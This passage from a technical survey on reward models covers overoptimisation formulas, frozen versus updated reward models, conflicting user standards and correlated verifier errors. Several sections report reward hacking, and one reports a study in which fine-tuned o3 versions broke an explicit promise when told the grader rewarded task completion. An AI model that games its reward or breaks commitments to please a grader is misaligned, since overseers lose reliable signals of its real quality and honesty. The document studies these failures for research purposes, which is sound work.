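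The developer should compare the policies at several stages of the trial, not only at the end. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two largest policies peaked after step 100 and then declined, so a 100-step trial would have missed the decline.

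## Optimising against a fixed reward model, and updating it

The longer a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the less its responses resemble those the reward model learned from, and the greater the risk of overoptimisation. A developer can stop training before the damage outweighs the gains, or update the reward model as the policy changes.

### How optimisation selects for errors

Developers usually measure how far training has moved a policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one,

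KL = E[ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

where the average runs over prompts and the trained policy's responses. The unit is the nat. A policy that has become e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to give each of its responses has moved by 1 nat.

Under a penalty of β times this distance, the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of reward, as in the derivation of POLAR. If the reward model's score is the true reward r plus an error ε, then

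π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) × exp(ε(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

An error in favour of a response therefore multiplies that response's probability, and a weaker penalty makes the multiplier larger. Suppose a policy gives a certain wrong answer once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model scores it 4 points above all the other answers, which tie. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 0.5% of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 23% of the time, and with β = 0.25, 99.9% of the time. An equally large error against a rare answer does less damage, because the policy almost never gave that answer anyway.

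Such a flaw barely shows up in ordinary tests. If the reward model is right about everything else, its mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is 4²/10,000, or 0.0016. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a small average error on the starting policy's responses does not guarantee a good policy after optimisation. They analyse a simplified case in which the reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. Lowering β brings the policy closer to the highest rewards but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only some values of β are acceptable. That range shrinks when an imperfect reward model is also used to weight the training examples.

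Best-of-N selects for errors in the same way. With the flaw above, it returns the wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9999^N. A team using N = 16 would get the wrong answer on about 0.16% of prompts, while a team using N = 10,000 with the same reward model, prompts and policy would get it on about 63%. The second team could easily miss the flaw in testing, because a sample of 2,000 responses has an 82% chance of not containing the wrong answer.

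### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and measured how the gold score changed.

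With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b d),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-N gain disappears at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning gain disappears at 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, reinforcement learning gains at most 1.36 points, at a distance of 2.7, and has lost them all at 7.4.

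Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the test extended the range from 5.9 nats to 10.

Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall. If the score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of score would bring

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

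points of quality. With variances of 3 and 1, that is three quarters of a point. The gains would be smaller than the scores suggest, but they would never reverse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to responses outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may continue to reward length well past the point where it helps. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can measure the noise, but it contains few of the responses that cause the reversal.

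Larger reward models and more data both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than one, while four times as much data helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the result is encouraging for reuse. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. They tried only these two sizes. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with a reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked after far fewer steps than the smaller ones, although the number of steps does not measure KL divergence.

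A developer can't find a safe KL divergence with best-of-N and then apply it to a reinforcement learning run, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same gain. Adding a KL penalty stopped the policy sooner, much as ending the run early would, but didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

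The gold model is also a limitation because it can't reveal mistakes it shares with the smaller models, or cases where people's labels differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Later work has mostly extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods, which train directly on preferences, also overoptimise. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not stop the overoptimisation.

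Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons, the policy moves by at most K nats, and any given response has a probability p of being relevant to the prompt, then

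gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that moves by K nats can't raise its average reward by more than σ√(2K), however good its reward model is. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the average. In this model, comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include. Once the first limit exceeds the second, further optimisation has no more information to use and can only exploit the reward model's errors.

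With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data support 7.6 nats, or about best-of-5,400, and a gain of up to 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would support 9.9 nats, or about ten times as many draws, but would raise the maximum gain by only 14%. If the original reward model were reused in an application where p is 0.1% because less of the old data is relevant, the limit would fall to 5.3 nats, or about best-of-550, which is a tenth as many draws as in the first application.

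These figures illustrate the formula but aren't suitable for setting a training budget, because p is a stylised quantity that a developer can't readily measure. The dependence on M has better support. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and it held with noisy labels and with both best-of-N and direct reweighting of the policy. One policy supplied all the responses, so the experiments don't show how the limit changes when a different policy replaces it.

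### Training new policies on a frozen reward model

Relearning means training a new policy from scratch on a reward model that was learned alongside another policy. It is a harder test of the reward model than continuing to train the first policy. While the first policy and the reward model learned together, people could correct each exploit soon after it appeared. The reward model had to be accurate only for the behaviour that policy produced as it learned, and a new policy may behave differently.

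Optimising against a fixed reward model can fail badly, as an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues shows. They froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues reproduce this result.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for causes of this fragility. In one test, they used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and generated preference labels from its known true reward. They kept the number of labels the same but varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each.

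Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise a likely reason, which is that a well-trained policy behaves mostly well, so the labels contain few examples of bad or middling behaviour. The reward function would then give poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out moving at random. They saw no significant effect of longer training in their simpler environments, where a table can list every state.

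The cause was different in those simpler environments. In one, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first policies rarely left that room, so the data hardly constrained the reward outside it, and the learned function sometimes gave very high values to states outside the room by accident. Some new policies did much better than the first ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning nearly zero true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the corresponding first policy.

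Averaging helps because the networks' accidental errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, the average error of five networks would vary 45% as much as a single network's error. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the first policies, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no reason to use it.

A reward function can also be wrong and still train good policies. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained one for a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. It should have given 1 when the agent covered the goal, but it gave 1 whenever no goal was visible. This produced the same rewards because the agent hid the goal by standing on it.

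Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners. The learned reward for reaching one was now about 0 because the other was still visible, and the reward for every other move was slightly less than 0. New policies trained on these distorted rewards did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned the most. But if the grid had contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on the learned reward would have gone straight to it. Inaccurate scores in a new setting are therefore a warning sign, and only a training run can show whether they lead to bad behaviour.

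Relearning succeeded in most of the tests by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They began with flawed rewards written by people. In a traffic simulation, for instance, rewarding average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramp so that no other vehicles could slow the traffic. The method repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction from simulated preferences. Where the original reward ranked two behaviours wrongly, the method lowers the reward for the worse one before raising it for the better one.

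The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, and these performed close to optimally in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment. Training for much longer did not hurt performance in traffic control and improved it in the pandemic simulation, but performance in insulin treatment eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for no more steps than the repair process used. Each result is an average of only three runs.

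The contrast with HalfCheetah may come from the reference policy, which kept a second kind of behaviour in the comparisons throughout. In a separate test, the repair method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, so variety of behaviour seems to matter more than quality. When half the comparisons instead paired two of the trained policy's own attempts, learning was generally slower and less stable. The repaired rewards also had the advantage of starting from a person's description of the task.

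These experiments all use games or simulated control tasks, and most of the new policies start from random behaviour. A new language policy normally starts from a trained model, so its first responses should be closer to the reward model's training data. Shi and colleagues found that a reward model adapted to a Llama policy became more useful for training a Mistral one. Relearning can fail, but how often it fails for language models is not yet known.

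### Updating the reward model during training

The developer can keep updating the reward model instead of freezing it. They train the policy for a while, sample its current responses, obtain labels for them, and train the reward model on the new labels, often together with old ones. They then resume training the policy. In the earlier example, 100 labelled responses from the starting policy would have had a 1% chance of including the overrated answer. Once training has raised the answer's frequency to 23%, 100 labelled responses would include it about 23 times, and the reward model could learn to give it a lower score.

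Leike and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback. They would also like the agent to help decide when it needs feedback, for instance by using uncertainty estimates, so that people don't have to watch the whole run.

Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each starts with a reward model as good for the current policy as the first was for the original one, the total gain is

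k × (d/k) × [a − b ln(d/k)] = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

Compared with a single round, this adds b × d × ln k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a distance of 7.4, one round gains nothing, two gain 2.6 points, four gain 5.1 and eight gain 7.7. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount but takes twice as many new updates as the last, so each update helps less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. It also can't hold if the rounds keep getting smaller.

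Updates can also do harm. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents IPVRM, a process reward model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. Since that chance changes with the policy, the researchers update IPVRM on the policy's latest attempts, using labels from a program that checks the final answers.

In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, simple updates on these attempts drove the reward model's accuracy towards chance. The policy then did worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. The labels were correct but unbalanced. On an easy problem, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the reward model can fit the labels by approving almost everything.

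Two corrections prevented the collapse. The first gives each correct attempt at a problem a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong one a weight of μ, where μ is the share of attempts that are correct. If 9 of 10 attempts are correct, the nine correct ones have a total weight of 0.9, the same as the wrong one. The second adds ln[μ/(1 − μ)], 2.2 in this example, to the model's score during the update. This accounts for the problem's difficulty, so training can focus on what distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

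Either correction alone stabilised training and worked better than simple updates, and the two together gave the best results. With a small Qwen policy, adding both raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 15.4% to 16.7%. The policies also received a reward from the answer-checking program throughout, so these results apply to a learned reward model used as a supplement. Training that depends entirely on a learned reward model could suffer more from a bad update.

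New labels don't always require new work from people. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a generative reward model, which is the policy in this setup. A second model, MetaRM, scores its critiques, because they had found that such models often choose the better response for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly.

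Part of the training data includes critiques written by people. At each step, the generative model writes its own critiques of the same responses, and a separate language model measures how well their main points match those of the human critiques. MetaRM first learns from these measurements, then scores critiques on the examples that have only a preference label. The same human critiques provide new labels whenever the generative model's critiques change.

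A frozen MetaRM was about as accurate as the updated one at first but gradually got worse, while the updated one stayed accurate. Training with updates also produced a better generative reward model, about as good as one trained with human critiques for all the data. Compared with training on preference labels alone, the full method added 26% to the time per step for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Without running some stages in parallel, it would have added 85% and 33%. The method needs a stored human answer that remains a good standard for new outputs, which is easier to find for critiques of fixed responses than for, say, open-ended stories.

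### What updating costs

Scores from before and after a reward model update are not directly comparable. Suppose a policy's average score rises from 1.0 to 1.4 over a period that includes an update. The policy may have improved, or the new version may give higher scores. To separate the two effects, a developer can score a fixed set of old responses with both versions. If the new version's average is 0.3 higher, only about 0.1 of the policy's gain can be attributed to better responses. Subtracting a constant in this way fails if the update changed scores for some kinds of response more than others, so the developer also needs a frozen judge, or people, to compare policies from different stages.

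Sharing becomes harder too, because each update to a shared reward model requires retesting every application. If 50 applications each needed four updates at different times, a shared model would go through 200 updates with 50 tests after each, or 10,000 tests. Fifty separate copies would need 200 tests, one after each update. The shared model could match that number if all the teams updated it together four times, but they would then have to fit their training runs to a common schedule.

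As a practical compromise, each team can copy the same frozen reward model, update its copy during its own training run, and send the new labels back for the next shared version. Sharing the labels is safer than sharing the updated copies. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest that a copy from the end of a long run may have been trained on too few examples of bad behaviour to train a new policy, whereas pooled labels from many policies and stages of training would include many more.

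A frozen reward model may need no updates for light use, such as choosing among 16 answers. In a long training run, even a developer who intends to keep the reward model frozen needs some labels from later stages to find out when true quality has peaked. Using those labels to update the model too requires little more than extra training and tests, provided that the developer keeps some aside to check the result.

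## Conflicting standards and shared errors

New labels can correct a reward model's mistakes, but they can't help when two applications require opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses. Sharing a verifier also carries a risk that its accuracy doesn't measure, because every system trained on its scores may learn the same mistakes, and a test that uses the same verifier will miss them.

### Opposite verdicts on one pair

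As with the question about a drug dose, a reward model that sees only a prompt x and two responses can't rank y₁ above y₂ for one application and below it for another. Ordinary preference training sides with the majority. If 70% of the labels favour y₁ and Δ is the score of y₁ minus the score of y₂, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

−0.7 ln σ(Δ) − 0.3 ln σ(−Δ).

When 70% of annotators prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, the loss is lowest at σ(Δ) = 0.7, where the score gap Δ is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but it ranks the two responses in the wrong order for everyone in the minority. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. The gap would be the same if everyone shared one standard and 30% of the labels were mistakes, so a developer can't tell from the score whether the minority is mistaken or wants something different.

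Optimisation can enlarge the majority's advantage. Take a policy that starts out equally likely to write either response and trains under a KL penalty of strength β. At the optimum, the odds in favour of y₁ are

exp(Δ/β) = (7/3)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the policy writes the majority's preferred response 70% of the time. With β = 0.25, it does so 97% of the time, so the 30% minority gets its preferred response only 3% of the time.

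The usual reply is to give the verifier each application's standard, as a rubric or a user profile, along with the responses. The policy needs the standard too. If it receives only x, it has to give both applications the same mix of answers, however well the verifier distinguishes the two applications.

### Judging for a particular user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a verifier gains from knowing what the user wants. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each comes from a different user and has about five criteria based on that user's stated needs. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of response as accurate, but on the user's criteria, those written to meet them averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about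 1.5.

Without information about the user, no model scored above 76% in any of the three subjects. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% to 76%, and scored 98% to 99% when given the user's profile and true criteria. The low scores therefore measure general judgement without a stated standard, and are weak evidence of how well verifiers apply one. General judgement did better than guessing partly because many personal criteria overlap with common ones, such as clear structure. The rejected responses were also rated 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, which probably made some pairs easier.

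The near-perfect scores are somewhat inflated because Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses by the same criteria it had followed or avoided when writing them. Each question also has only one user, so a verifier never has to reverse its verdict on a pair of responses when the criteria change. Pairing every question with two users who want opposite answers would test this directly.

Few applications have a list of each user's true criteria, but many have a record of what the user asked before. When Ma and colleagues added ten relevant items from this record to the prompt, verifiers were less accurate than with no user information. They then trained a separate model to infer criteria from the record. The inferred criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level, but verifiers given the true criteria were still much more accurate. Working out what a user wants therefore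 seems harder than judging whether a response provides it.

### Instructions written for another domain

A developer can also describe the standard for a whole domain. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with "evaluation skills", documents that contain principles for particular situations and a procedure for comparing responses. A language model drafts several versions from 100 labelled cases. The version that works best on those cases goes into the verifier's prompt, and the verifier's weights stay the same.

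Skills raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%. Asking the same model to write a new rubric for every prompt lowered accuracy to 50.6%. In a sample of the failures, 34% had missing criteria and 24% had criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. The model wrote each rubric from the prompt alone, so it couldn't tailor the criteria to the differences between responses.

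The benefit depends on using the right skill. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on four parts of RewardBench and RewardBench 2, converted from the relative changes that Yue and colleagues report. "Focus" tests whether a verifier recognises answers that stay on topic.

| Tested on | No skill (%) | Its own skill (%) | Factuality skill (%) | Focus skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 81.0 |
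| Difficult chat | 64.6 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| Factuality | 52.2 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 41.1 |
| Focus | 74.4 | 80.5 | 68.6 | 80.5 |

The focus skill raised the score in its own domain by 6 points but lowered it by 13 points on ordinary chat (a relative fall of 14%) and by 11 on factuality. Skills transferred better between reasoning and mathematics. A skill written for RewardBench's reasoning questions raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's mathematics from 59.0% to 71.5%, as much as the skill written for that subject. One likely reason is that the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on the client, while the right balance between staying on topic and adding useful facts depends on each client's preferences.

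These results partly support the reply, because changing only the instructions substantially changed the standard the verifier applied. They also mean that somebody has to choose the right instructions for each request. A single skill with separate branches for four domains helped stronger judges on JudgeBench but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which had trouble following the branches. A developer with a small verifier should therefore select the relevant instructions beforehand instead of including them all.

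### Criteria for every prompt

Written criteria may also leave out part of what makes a response good. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested this by combining a rubric with two other kinds of score. Before training begins, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model turns exact requirements, such as a word limit, into short programs. A language model later marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet. It also gives the response an overall score without using the rubric. If the three scores run from 0 to 1, the reward is

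R = (rubric score + program score + α × overall score) / (2 + α).

With α = 1, consider a response that scores 0.7 on the rubric, passes one of two programs, and has an overall score of 0.8. Its combined score is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.67. If a prompt has no exact requirements, the program score is omitted and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

On RewardBench 2, the rubric, a long list of criteria, scored 77.0 alone, while the overall score, a general impression, reached 80.0. Combining the two raised the result to 84.7, and adding the programs raised it to 85.1. Because the combination was more accurate than either method alone, a verifier that receives a client's rubric should probably keep some freedom to judge the response as a whole.

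Weng and colleagues also compared several rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter policy with each, keeping the prompts and settings the same. One was an off-the-shelf scalar reward model from the Skywork family. It nearly matched the full combination on writing quality, raising the policy's WritingBench score from 50.4 to 58.7, compared with 59.3 for the combination. But it did much worse than the combination on requirements specific to one prompt. On IFEval, which tests exact instructions, it lowered the score from 57.1 to 56.1, while the combination raised it to 69.2.

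Because these criteria come from the prompt alone, two applications that send the same prompt will get the same rubric. To apply its own standards, each client would have to edit the rubrics or add standing instructions, and anything it couldn't put into words would be left to the verifier's general judgement. Written criteria do at least let clients see where they disagree before anyone trains a policy.

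### One verifier's mistakes in many systems

Suppose training on a verifier's scores raises a policy's average score by 0.4, of which 0.1 is better quality and 0.3 is verifier error in the policy's favour. If the developer evaluates the policy with the same verifier, it will again appear to have improved by 0.4. A larger test set makes that figure more precise but doesn't separate the quality gain from the error.

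Sharing the verifier changes how such failures are distributed. If each verifier has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, then on average five out of fifty applications will be affected, whether or not they share a verifier. With fifty independent verifiers, at least one application is almost certain to be affected, but the chance that all of them are is negligible. If they share one verifier, there is a 90% chance that none is affected and a 10% chance that all are. A flaw in the shared verifier only has to be corrected once, but there is no unaffected application to reveal it by comparison.

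Using different reward models provides less protection against shared errors if they were built on the same base model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model as their base. This concentration wasn't necessary for quality. When they trained reward models on 40 base models, the best alternatives of similar size beat the Llama versions by 3% to 14%, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were consistently ahead.

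That leaderboard is now two years old, and developers may now favour a different family of base models. Yue and colleagues included seven trained reward models in their main comparison in 2026, and at least five of them started from Qwen models. This suggests that developers may have switched from one popular base to another without using a wider range, though the comparison covers only a selection of reward models.

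A common base doesn't prove that two verifiers make the same mistakes. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studies ways to combine verifiers, provides some evidence that they do. It tests an older statistical method that assumes verifiers err independently, given whether an answer is correct. On answers from two Llama models to five sets of questions, this method did worse than a plain average of the scores in 7 of 10 cases. Lee and colleagues also found that the verifiers' scores were correlated after accounting for whether each answer was correct. But nine open models were close to independent on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, so the amount of shared error varies with the task and the verifiers. These results don't isolate the effect of a common base. Verifiers' extra leniency towards their own family's errors is more direct evidence of a family effect.

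Correlation sharply limits what additional verifiers can contribute. If m verifiers have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, nine verifiers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

### Does a shared verifier reward grader-pleasing?

A policy might learn from a shared verifier a general habit of doing whatever graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its work. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The model is a reward-seeker to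 the extent that the copies then behave differently, each in the direction its supposed grader rewards.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, a model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed programming style preferences also gained influence during training, while the relative influence of other authorities changed little.

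In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to explain the different results.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy mathematical model, in which sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for testing such hypotheses quantitatively by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

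None of this work compares one shared verifier with several, so any conclusion about sharing is an inference. The argument against sharing is that once a policy has learned what one verifier tends to reward, that knowledge raises its reward in every application. With fifty different verifiers, the policy would have to learn what each one tends to reward and work out which one applied.

But sharing one verifier could also reduce deliberate grader-pleasing, even if it makes bad habits more uniform. A policy that faces the same verifier throughout training can learn its preferences as fixed habits, such as making every answer long, without reasoning about a grader. Højmark and colleagues count a policy as reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about that grader. Training with several verifiers might encourage this, because it becomes useful for the policy to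 work out which one is grading. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a policy on the same tasks, one with a single verifier and one with several, and applying the contrastive test to both.

### Evaluation by a different judge

The simplest protection against shared errors is to evaluate a policy with a judge that was not used to train it. Ma and colleagues did this on their personalised benchmark. They used each of six scalar reward models, none of which received user information, to train a small policy with PPO. A language model from a different family than the reward models then scored the policies' answers against the users' criteria. This judge had agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs.

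Before training, the policy's average score from the separate judge was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model raised this to 0.33, but the 20-billion-parameter version lowered it to 0.08, and one Skywork model lowered it to 0.09. The last two reward models might well have scored the policies they trained as improvements, because PPO raises the training reward when it works. The runs had no KL penalty, which probably made the failures worse.

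A separate evaluator helps only where its errors differ from the verifier's. If the policy has learned to exploit a type of flawed answer, and the evaluator also approves 60% of such answers, it can catch at most 40% of them. Training the evaluator from a different base model and on different preference data should reduce this overlap, and people can also check a small sample directly. If 5% of a policy's responses contain a mistake that people would recognise, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one such response.

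### Combining verifiers without labels

Developers can also combine several verifiers during selection or training. A plain average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one, and telling them apart normally requires labelled answers. FUSE estimates the verifiers' accuracy from their pattern of agreement.

The idea is easiest to see with three verifiers that answer +1 for "correct" and −1 for "wrong". Suppose that half the answers are correct and that the verifiers err independently. Two of them then agree more often than chance only because both track the truth. If verifier j has accuracy πⱼ, averaged over correct and wrong answers, the covariance between verifiers j and k is

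C(j, k) = (2πⱼ − 1)(2πₖ − 1).

For accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the covariances are 0.48 for the first and second verifiers, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. A developer who sees only the covariances can recover the first accuracy from

(2π₁ − 1)² = C(1, 2) × C(1, 3) / C(2, 3) = 0.64,

which gives π₁ = 90%.

This calculation overestimates the accuracy of verifiers that tend to make the same mistakes. If the second and third verifiers shared errors in this way, their covariance might rise from 0.24 to 0.48. The estimated accuracies of the three verifiers would then be 78%, 92% and 78%, so the best verifier would look worse than the second-best.

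FUSE tries to limit this problem before estimating anything. It converts each verifier's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, choosing cut-offs that make the verdicts look as independent as possible, which it can measure without labels. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy, uses the accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to these probabilities. The table shows how often different methods selected a correct answer from 50 or 100 candidates.

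| Questions and policy | Random choice (%) | Best single verifier (%) | Plain average (%) | FUSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 70B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 64.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, Llama 8B | 28.3 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 42.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 54.3 |
| Olympiad problems, Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 59.7 | 63.8 | 63.8 |

GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many fields. FUSE's lead over the best single verifier is a real advantage, because identifying that verifier required the correct answers. But combining verifiers adds little when all of them are close to guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, averaging seven verifiers was slightly worse than choosing at random, and FUSE gained only 2 points.

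Lee and colleagues compared FUSE with Weaver, which learns verifier weights from a few labelled questions. On a mixture of five benchmarks with answers from the 8-billion-parameter policy, FUSE led by 4.3 points when Weaver's labels came from all five benchmarks and by 6.8 points when they came from only one. Weights learned on one task may therefore work poorly on another, while FUSE can estimate new weights for each question.

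Running many verifiers takes a lot of compute, and these experiments test selection and provide no evidence about long reinforcement learning runs. The method also assumes that more than half of the verifiers do better than chance. No method based on agreement can detect a mistake that all the verifiers make, because their scores look the same as they would for a correct answer. Only a person or a program that checks the answer directly can catch it.
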